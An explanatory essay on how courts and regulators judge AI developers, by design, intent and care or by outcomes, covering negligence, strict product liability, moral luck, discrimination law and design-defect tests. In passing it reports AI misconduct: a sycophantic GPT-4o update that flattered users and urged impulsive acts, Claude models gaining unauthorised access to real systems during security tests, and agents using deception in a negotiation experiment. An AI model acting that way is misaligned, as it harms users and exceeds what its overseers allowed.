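# Judging AI developers by design or by outcome

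## What a standard of responsibility can look at

When an AI system harms someone, a court or regulator can judge its developer in two broad ways. A design-based standard judges the developer by what it intended, chose and did when it built and released the system. An outcome-based standard judges it by the harm the system causes in use. By October 2026, people in both the United States and Europe were disputing which standard to apply. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reported growing support for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however much care it took. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over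 AI liability rules*, described a split among the governing parties in the European Parliament over whether AI companies should be liable for harm as other manufacturers are.

### Intention, design, care and harm

There are four things a judge or regulator might examine, and arguments about AI liability often slide from one to another without notice.

Intention is what the developer wanted to happen. In US law, a person suing for an intentional tort must prove that the defendant meant to cause harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of someone who punches a bystander. A defendant who meant the harm is also more likely to owe punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment. AI companies rarely set out to injure their own users, so a standard based on intention alone would apply to very few cases. Some plaintiffs do allege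 intentional harm, however. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the October suits include a claim of deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide, along with claims about carelessness and faulty products.

Design is what the developer built, which is hard to define for software that learns from data. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares a traditional program to a vending machine because the programmer fixes the response to each input in advance. A spam filter that learns from examples works out its own rules, and its makers may never have written or read them. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would define "design" to include the choice of training data, the training and testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" in the finished system, even if nobody chose them. Courts have their own tests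 for whether a design is defective, such as whether a safer one was available at acceptable cost.

Care is how the developer did its work: what it tested, which warnings it followed up, and what safeguards it was willing to pay for. Negligence, the most common claim in this area, is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), courts in negligence cases weigh the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm, and the burden of adequate safeguards.

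A developer's care doesn't determine whether its design is safe, because tests can miss a flaw and a careless company can get lucky. The Senate bill treats care and design as separate grounds for liability. A claimant could win by showing either that the developer failed to take reasonable care or that the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous. In the second case, it would be no defence that the developer "exercised all possible care". Existing US product law separates the two less clearly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how "strict" product liability has moved back toward negligence for designs and warnings, because the plaintiff now has to show that the maker passed over a reasonable alternative design or left out an adequate warning.

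Harm is what happened to people afterwards, and someone has to decide which harms count. The Senate bill would cover death, injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. European law counts different harms. EU member states must write a new product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) under its own brand will then be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

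The design-based standard covers intention, design and care. All three are settled by the day of release, so an inspector with full access to the company's files could in principle judge them before the first user signed up. An outcome-based standard can be applied only after people have started using the system.

A standard that looks at outcomes can take two forms. One is liability for a single injury, where a person shows that the system harmed them and the developer pays. Kahn's example is a tiger owner, who in many places is liable for anyone the animal hurts, regardless of the precautions taken. The other form is judgment by a rate. A regulator counts the harm among all users and compares it with the harm that would have occurred without the system. The difference is the excess harm, which the regulator can measure without any particular victim coming forward.

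Judging a product by its net effect and judging it injury by injury can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a medical chatbot prevents 100 deaths a year by sending people to hospital in time, and causes ten by reassuring people who should have gone. By its net effect, it saves 90 lives a year. Judged injury by injury, it leaves ten families with a claim, while most of the 100 survivors don't know that it saved them.

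Product law rarely makes a seller liable just because its product injured someone. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but, according to the Congressional Research Service, must prove, among other things, that the product was defective when the defendant sold it. Strict product liability is therefore partly an outcome standard and partly a design standard, even when politicians propose it as a way to avoid judging design.

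### What triggers responsibility and what proves it

The trigger of responsibility is the fact that, once proved, makes the developer answerable. Evidence is whatever helps to prove that fact. In a negligence case, the trigger is carelessness that led to harm, which the jury has to infer from evidence such as emails, test reports and the plaintiff's injuries.

Outcomes can therefore matter a great deal under a design-based standard, as evidence of bad design. Under the Senate bill, for example, a court could infer a defect from the incident itself, without proof of a specific flaw, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not due solely to other causes. This rule works well for a toaster that catches fire but much less well for a chatbot whose user self-harms, because people who have never used a chatbot also self-harm.

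Evidence about a model's design can also support claims about an outcome. If a company's own tests before release showed a model agreeing with despairing users, a plaintiff can use the results to argue that the model did the same in the conversation at issue and made things worse. *Operational Agency* (2026) also treats design choices as evidence of care, including whether the safeguards were brittle or robust, whether a human could step in, and what constraints the developer trained into the model. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that if a developer kept poor logs or retained only some of them, courts should treat this as evidence of a defective design and could shift the burden of proof to whichever party was best placed to preserve the record.

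The distinction matters most to a developer that has a good explanation for the harm its systems have caused. If harm is only evidence of fault, the developer can reply that it tested properly and that nobody knew of a safer design, but that reply is irrelevant if harm itself triggers responsibility.

### How a claim works

Most US claims over injuries from AI fall under tort law, the body of rules on compensation for wrongful or injurious acts. It is mainly state law, and judges made most of it, case by case. To win a negligence claim the injured person, the plaintiff, ordinarily has to prove four elements, which the Congressional Research Service illustrates with a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road:

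- Duty. The defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care, as drivers owe reasonable care to pedestrians.
- Breach. The defendant fell short of it, here by looking at the phone.
- Causation. The injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough. Usually that means the defendant could reasonably have anticipated an injury of this kind, which lawyers call foreseeability.
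- Damage. The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises. Courts are more reluctant where the only loss is money.

A case can fail on any of these. In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone, and argues that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans. If the court agrees that it had no duty to warn, a claim for failing to warn will fail, however good or bad the design was.

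Breach concerns design and care, while causation and damage concern the outcome. Negligence is thus a design-based standard that also requires harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove a breach but must still prove causation, which may be the hardest part. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. Herbosch is less worried, and points out that courts have long dealt with similar uncertainty in medical malpractice, where it is often unclear how a treatment affected a patient's recovery.

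Plaintiffs can sue under several legal theories at once. The National Law Review describes one complaint against the maker of an AI tool that lists design defect, manufacturing defect, failure to warn, negligence and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Someone who reads in the news that a company was "sued over harm" can therefore tell very little about which standard will decide the case.

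Civil claims require a lower level of proof than criminal charges. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, requires a claim to be "more probably true than not true". The New Mexico Supreme Court's *UJI 13 304 NMRA* (2025), which is for state juries, adds that evenly balanced evidence is not enough. A juror should therefore find for the plaintiff only if they put the chance that the claim is true above 50%.

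All of this happens after someone has been harmed, but regulation can act earlier. A legislature or agency can set safety requirements or require a licence before release, and can fine a company that breaks the rules even if nobody has been harmed yet. Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but they usually treat compliance as necessary, not sufficient, for showing reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep both liability and regulation, but would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, partly because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots and faces claims over several teenagers' suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) uses the case to argue for duties that apply before release, since no federal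 law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children.

The European debate is largely about this same choice. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc quotes the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who wants a new liability act and compares harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Stanciuc also quotes the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari, who thinks the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is already a full rulebook.

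Regulation and liability can each judge a developer by design or by outcome. A negligence suit comes after the harm but depends on how the developer behaved, and a regulator that demands a clinical trial measures outcomes before the product goes on sale.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 10 million users. Even without the chatbot, 1,000 serious self-harm events a year would be expected among them. The company releases an update meant to make the chatbot warmer, and over the next year there are 1,150. The update caused the extra 150, but nobody can tell which of the 1,150 those are.

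No real developer has a baseline that clean, but the rest of the set-up is fairly realistic. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got through. The company's automated evaluations "generally looked good", and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests for release tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI went ahead, and began to undo the update three days after completing the release.

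Warmth alone can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models on about 1,600 conversations whose replies they had rewritten to be warmer without changing the content, then compared them with the originals on factual and medical questions. The warm models' rate of wrong answers was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. They mostly did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers retrained two of the models to be cold instead, reliability held steady or improved, so retraining as such was not the cause. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody measured self-harm in either case, so the invented example is assuming that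 a model agreeing too readily leads to a person coming to harm.

In that example, the company wanted a kinder product, and the update passed all of the company's tests. A judge who looked only at the intention and the test results would find no fault with the company, even though there were 150 more serious self-harm events that year than there would have been without the update.

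## What the developer intended and knew

In the invented example, how much blame the company deserves depends partly on what its managers knew. Perhaps nobody at the company suspected that warmth could be dangerous, or perhaps an engineer warned the managers and they released the update anyway.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and good faith

American criminal lawyers use the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures, to sort states of mind. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, lists its four levels as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The company acts with purpose if it wants users to hurt themselves. It acts with knowledge if it doesn't want this but is practically certain that the update will have that effect. It is reckless if its managers are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. It is negligent if a reasonable company would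 have noticed a risk, even if its managers did not.

Good faith means that the managers honestly believed what they said and weren't trying to cheat anyone. A company can act in good faith and still be negligent, because an honest belief can be unreasonable. Good faith often reduces what a defendant owes without removing its liability. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer's good-faith efforts to obey discrimination law can protect it from punitive damages for a manager's misconduct. The employer may still owe compensation.

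A defendant has the intent needed for an intentional tort if they either meant to cause the result or knew it was nearly certain to follow. The classic case is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. The court held that he was liable for battery if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit there, even if he had no wish to hurt her.

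That rule would cause trouble if courts applied it to products with millions of users. A company with 10 million users can be nearly certain that its product will hurt somebody, and so can any carmaker. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, therefore limits the rule to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person, or to someone in a small group in one place. A developer that expects 150 injuries somewhere among its users knows, in the ordinary sense, that people will be hurt, but it probably hasn't committed an intentional tort.

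Fraud requires a false statement, made to get someone to rely on it, by a speaker who knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true. A company that tells parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers, and honestly believes it, hasn't committed fraud, although it may have been careless. Punitive damages also depend on the defendant's state of mind. In California, a plaintiff seeking them must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety. An internal warning that managers ignored can therefore multiply what a company pays, even if the plaintiff could have won ordinary compensation without it.

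A rule based on knowledge gives companies a reason not to look for problems. Courts can partly address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gervais and Nay think the doctrine could cover a developer that declines to stress-test an opaque system when tests are available. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so merely failing to run a test would not be enough.

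### Blame and luck

The case for judging developers by what they intended and knew rests on an argument about luck:

1. People deserve blame only for what they control.
2. The results of an action depend partly on things that the person doesn't control.
3. So two people who make the same choice with the same knowledge deserve the same blame, whatever happens next.

Suppose two companies skip the same safety test. One company's model turns out to be harmless, and the other's encourages a user's suicide. By this argument, the two companies are equally to blame, and a court that punishes only the second company is punishing it for bad luck.

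The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976, and neither thought that the argument settled it. Nagel's example is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he hits and kills a child who runs into the road, we blame him far more than if the road had been empty, although he was equally negligent either way. Nagel saw the force of the first premise but thought that it proved too much. People don't control their temperament, their upbringing or the situations they face, so if we can't blame them for anything that depends on luck, we can hardly blame them at all.

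Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander won't, and he may want to make amends. We would think less of him if he shrugged and said that he had driven carefully. This suggests that a person can have a special connection to a harm, and perhaps a reason to repair it, without being guilty.

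The second premise also fits large developers less well than it fits drivers. One driver's record depends heavily on who happens to step into the road. But if 10 million users each run an independent one-in-100,000 risk of injury, the expected number of injuries is 100, and the total will usually fall between about 80 and 120. Chance then determines who is injured but has little effect on how many people are. A developer can still be unlucky if its model has a flaw that no reasonable test would have found.

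Even if the luck argument is right about blame, a court can order a developer to pay compensation without blaming it. If the developer doesn't pay, the injured person bears the loss, and that person was also unlucky and usually had less control over the system. Ordinary people seem able to separate blame from compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

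A defender of the intention standard can reply that the public will read any judgment against a company as a verdict of guilt, and can ask why the company should pay rather than the taxpayer or the victim's insurer. The question is a good one, but the usual answers concern who profits from the risk and who can reduce it, not what the company intended. The luck argument is therefore a good reason to punish only developers who knew about or intended something bad, but a much weaker reason to excuse other developers from compensating victims.

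### Programs that lack intentions

The intentions discussed so far were those of managers, but when an AI system acts on its own, there may be no human who intended the harmful act. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user asked for something lawful and the developer built a general tool, so a plaintiff who must prove intent cannot identify anyone who intended the copying.

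*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the problem that if liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving a job to an AI program, which doesn't have intentions in the way humans do. For example, a US politician suing for defamation can win damages only by showing that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot that invents a criminal record has no beliefs about whether the record is real, so a newspaper could gain immunity by replacing its reporters with software. Ayres and Balkin think that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent in place of a human.

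Ayres and Balkin's solution is to apply objective standards to the people who build and use the program. An objective standard compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. On this view, a defamatory chatbot resembles a badly designed product more than a malicious journalist. Its designers should have to choose training material carefully, filter outputs, test for problems and keep fixing them. In some settings, Ayres and Balkin would require more than reasonable care. For instance, a company that uses AI to do the work of a trustee would owe the same very high level of care as a human trustee.

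Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law considers a speaker's state of mind. Courts protect speakers who make honest mistakes because the fear of being sued might stop people from saying true and valuable things. A program isn't afraid of anything, so it doesn't need this protection. One objection is that the company behind the program is afraid of lawsuits, and might make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all. They reply that courts don't protect a malicious speaker just because listeners want to hear the speech. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a cautious chatbot would withhold true statements as well as false ones. But they propose liability for carelessness in defamation cases, which would give a careful developer less reason to silence its model than strict liability would.

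Gervais and Nay think courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They point out that intent in law has never been only a matter of what was in someone's mind. A man who signed a contract to sell his farm and later claimed he was joking had to go through with the sale because his conduct looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. In the same way, a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another, and hold the humans behind the system responsible for it.

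They propose five factors for deciding when to do this: how much the system acts on its own initiative, whether it persists toward a goal, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and how risky or vulnerable the setting is. To test persistence, they asked an AI agent 50 times to build a small web server while they sabotaged the work with missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence and used deception to get better terms.

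These experiments are much more relevant to some kinds of harm than others. If an agent lies to win a negotiation, the lie serves the goal its user set, and the analogy with human intent is fairly close. In the warm chatbot's case, nobody set self-harm as a goal, and there's no sign that the model pursued it. Two of the five factors, opacity and danger, also have little to do with intention, because a system can be opaque or dangerous without aiming at anything. They are instead reasons for making it easier to sue. Gervais and Nay might accept this, since they regard intent as a tool for assigning responsibility.

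The two proposals are more similar than they appear. Gervais and Nay list Ayres and Balkin among the writers who deny that AI can have intentions, but Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Both pairs oppose making the AI system itself a defendant. Jurors may find that harder to accept. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors scenarios in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Much of the blame went to the victim or the person using the AI rather than the company that had deployed it.

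### Why the developer's aim says little about the model

Even conclusive proof that a developer wanted a safe model is weak evidence that it built one, because training selects for whatever scores well. In a common method, the model produces several answers to a prompt, people or other models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer chooses the prompts and the scoring. But a model that has learned to give good advice may be impossible to tell apart from one that has learned to give answers people like until a user asks for approval of a terrible plan.

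In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always follow the Model Spec, its published account of how they should behave, and gives four reasons. Training may lag behind the latest version of the Spec, may accidentally teach the wrong thing, and cannot cover every situation that arises in real use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

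Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the same problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post about the company's research into the inner workings of its models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, gives an example from older models. Training on cases that resembled one test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalized better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

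So developers have some influence over what a model learns, and the results are often good. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time to be "pretty well aligned" but worried about future ones. But a court has to decide about one model and one kind of harm, and the developer's good intentions are a poor substitute for evidence of how that model behaved.

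A developer may know that its models could behave in ways it does not intend. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in which testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company added that it had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the break-ins, but the company could hardly claim that such behaviour was unimaginable.

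Gervais and Nay expect that as this kind of evidence accumulates, courts will ask more often whether a developer was reckless and less often whether it was negligent. This seems right for specific, documented faults. But a company shouldn't be called reckless just because it knows that models sometimes misbehave. Every developer knows that, and recklessness requires knowingly taking a substantial risk without good reason.

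### What a published specification proves

Suppose ChatGPT flatters a user into abandoning medical treatment, and the user sues. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to avoid sycophancy. OpenAI could cite that instruction as evidence that it didn't want the flattery, and the user could cite it as evidence that OpenAI had recognised flattery as a problem. It is less clear whether the instruction was a promise to the user.

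Most of the Model Spec reads as an aspiration. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version, describes it as "how we want our models to behave". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already acknowledged that the company's production models did not fully reflect the text, and OpenAI repeated the warning for the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it usually writes the Spec to be up to three months ahead of what its models do. A user who claims to have relied on the Spec as a guarantee would have to explain why they did so despite these warnings.

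Some passages are closer to promises, because they concern what OpenAI will do. The company commits never to use its hidden instructions in ChatGPT to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A flaw in training does not excuse breaking commitments like these. If internal records showed that OpenAI had trained a model to keep people talking for the sake of revenue, a plaintiff could argue that the public statement was deceptive.

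OpenAI also tests its models against the Spec, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. The test uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, so the score doesn't measure how often a model breaks the rules in real conversations. But if a company's own test shows that a model regularly fails in cases involving, say, users in crisis, and the company releases it anyway, the result is good evidence that the company knew about the problem.

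Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, would be harder for a plaintiff to use in this way. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A plaintiff can compare a transcript with a rule, but would struggle to show that a single conversation revealed a lack of good character. Anthropic also tells Claude to put human oversight first because current models may have flawed values, which is close to an admission that training may not produce the character the constitution describes.

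### Intent and effect in discrimination law

US employment law has applied both an intent standard and an effect standard for more than 50 years. Under the intent standard, called disparate treatment, a worker has to prove that the employer's motive for treating them worse was a characteristic such as race or sex. The effect standard, called disparate impact, requires no proof of motive and covers practices that look neutral but exclude one group disproportionately without a good enough reason.

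The second idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had openly kept Black workers in the lowest-paid department of a North Carolina power station. When the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the company began to require a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the rule were doing the better jobs well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers anyway, because the requirements excluded them and the company hadn't shown that the diploma or the tests measured ability to do the job.

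Federal agencies use a rule of thumb to spot such effects, generally treating a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose an AI tool screens 400 men and 300 women, and passes 200 of the men and 105 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% threshold. At least 120 women would have had to pass to meet it.

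The ratio can mislead when the numbers are small. If five of ten men pass and three of ten women do, the ratio is 0.60, but the gap would close if two more women passed. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the difference. In the larger example, the gap is nearly four standard deviations, and courts usually become suspicious at two or three.

An employer with a bad ratio can still defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less effect on the excluded group. The inquiry therefore starts with the measured outcome, but much of the rest concerns design.

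The difference between the two standards is greatest when an employer or legislature knows about an effect but doesn't want it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans priority for government jobs. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known whom it would exclude. The Court upheld the law, since under the Constitution a challenger has to show that the legislature acted at least partly because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. Knowledge of the result could make the boy in *Garratt* liable, but it isn't enough to show that a legislature intentionally discriminated.

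A similar distinction has already affected a lawsuit over AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday after employers that used its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his claim of disparate impact to continue. In May 2025 the judge let him pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40.

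In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allowed, arguing that the rules push employers to take race into account to avoid being sued. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, then moved to close those based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funds. Workers can still bring these cases themselves, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and the President cannot repeal a statute. But they have to find the data and pay for the statistics without the government's help.

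States have also been making rules. Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, then replaced it in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues write that under the new law, if someone sues under state law for discrimination in an important decision that an automated system materially influenced, developers and deployers share fault according to how much each contributed.

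## When a design counts as defective

Strict product liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's motives and knowledge, and the injured person must show that the product was defective. This is fairly easy when one item left the factory broken, but much harder when every copy is the same and the complaint is that the maker should have designed it differently, as is usual with AI models.

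### From Greenman to the Third Restatement

In the 19th century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue only the seller they had bought it from. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how the arrival of the car changed this. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let an injured driver sue the manufacturer for negligence, although he had bought the car from a dealer. But injured buyers, who were outsiders to the company, still had to find a careless act within it.

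In 1944 the California Supreme Court heard the case of a waitress who was holding a bottle of Coca-Cola when it exploded. Justice Roger Traynor thought she shouldn't have to prove negligence. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, he argued that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against the remaining injuries as a cost of doing business.

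Traynor was writing only for himself, but the court adopted his view in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. The screws that held the machine together were too weak for its vibration. Yuba argued that he had waited too long to tell the company about a breach of warranty. The court held that this didn't matter, because a manufacturer is strictly liable when it sells a product with a defect that injures someone.

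Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, put a similar rule into section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts. The section makes a seller liable for a defective product that is "unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care. An official comment defines this as more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. By that test, whiskey contaminated with fusel oil is unreasonably dangerous, but good whiskey is not, even though it makes people drunk.

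Most cases at that time concerned individual items that had come out wrong. Over the following decades, more and more plaintiffs sued over products that had come out exactly as planned. In 1998 the Institute's Third Restatement divided defects into three kinds, in section 2:

- Manufacturing defect. The product departs from its intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
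- Design defect. A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- Warning defect. Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

A kettle whose handle snaps because of an air bubble in the plastic has a manufacturing defect. If every kettle of that model has a handle too thin to hold the weight of the water, the design is defective. If the kettle spits boiling water when full and nothing on the box mentions this, it has a warning defect. Prescription drugs have their own rule.

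### Why design cases examine the maker's choices

In the case of the air bubble, jurors can compare the broken kettle with the others. They don't need to know how the bubble got there, how many inspectors the factory employed or what a better factory would have cost. In a design case, all the kettles are alike, so jurors need another standard. American courts have developed two.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given what a safer version would have cost.

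The California Supreme Court combined the two tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a loader on sloping ground when the load began to shift. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had side supports, a roll bar and seat belts. The court held that a plaintiff can win under either test. Consumer expectations are a minimum, so a design that meets them can still be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the burden of proof shifts to the manufacturer to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

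In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan reproduces the instruction that California judges now give to juries. It lists the gravity and likelihood of the possible harm, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and that design's cost and disadvantages. A jury deciding whether the maker was negligent would consider much the same things. If a guard would have cost $2 million and prevented three injuries costing $1 million each, jurors would probably find the design defective and the maker negligent for leaving out the guard. In a case about the Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeal court ruled that a jury could not find General Motors negligent in its design while also finding that the design was not defective.

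This is why "strict" liability for designs is less strict than it sounds, though it still differs from negligence. In California the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and *Barker* lets jurors use hindsight, so not knowing about the danger is no excuse. The Third Restatement is more favorable to manufacturers, since it covers only foreseeable risks and requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design.

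Courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show an alternative design. *Law Proofing the Future* presents this requirement as part of current doctrine, but Sharkey writes that it has not been widely adopted, although most courts use some form of risk-utility test. Keating (2024) points out in *Is the Third Restatement of Design Defect a Defective Product?* that a Restatement is supposed to describe existing law and tidy it a little. This rule went further than many judges would. A sensible plaintiff will offer an alternative design anyway, because it is hard to persuade a jury that a danger was avoidable without showing how.

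In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court confined the consumer-expectations test to cases in which everyday experience tells jurors how safe a product should be. Jurors know that a car shouldn't explode at a stoplight, but few know how its front wheel should behave in a particular collision, so in such a case they have to weigh risks and benefits with the help of experts.

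### Applying the tests to a trained model

A court must first accept that the model is a product, and the law on this is unsettled. SCOCAblog describes California courts that disagreed about whether social media and ride-hailing apps are products. Some ruled that an app is not a product because it is not a physical object.

If the model is a product, the consumer-expectations test suits the most shocking cases. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a homework assistant shouldn't help a 15-year-old plan a suicide. They would find it much harder to say how often an ordinary user expects a chatbot to agree with a bad idea, or what that user expects after six months of daily conversation. Expectations also change, so as people get used to chatbots that make things up, a developer could argue that nobody expects the truth from them.

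The consumer expectations test works badly for people harmed by a product they never used. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which someone turned fertiliser into a bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed a victim's claim against the manufacturer because the victim couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, the victim of a cyberattack might lose because the model did what the attacker expected.

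The risk-utility test raises a different problem, that of deciding what counts as the design. Ramakrishnan accepts that the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, is part of it, so a plaintiff can object if the developer tells the model to give high priority to pleasing users. But the model's weights, the numbers that largely determine how it behaves, come from an automated search, and Ramakrishnan calls them "discovered rather than designed". A developer might write a perfect system prompt and still release a model with a dangerous tendency that testing would have revealed. Asking jurors about "an alternative design" would then be a confusing way to ask whether the company tested enough. Sharkey, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, replies that choices about settings, training data and testing can all support a product liability claim.

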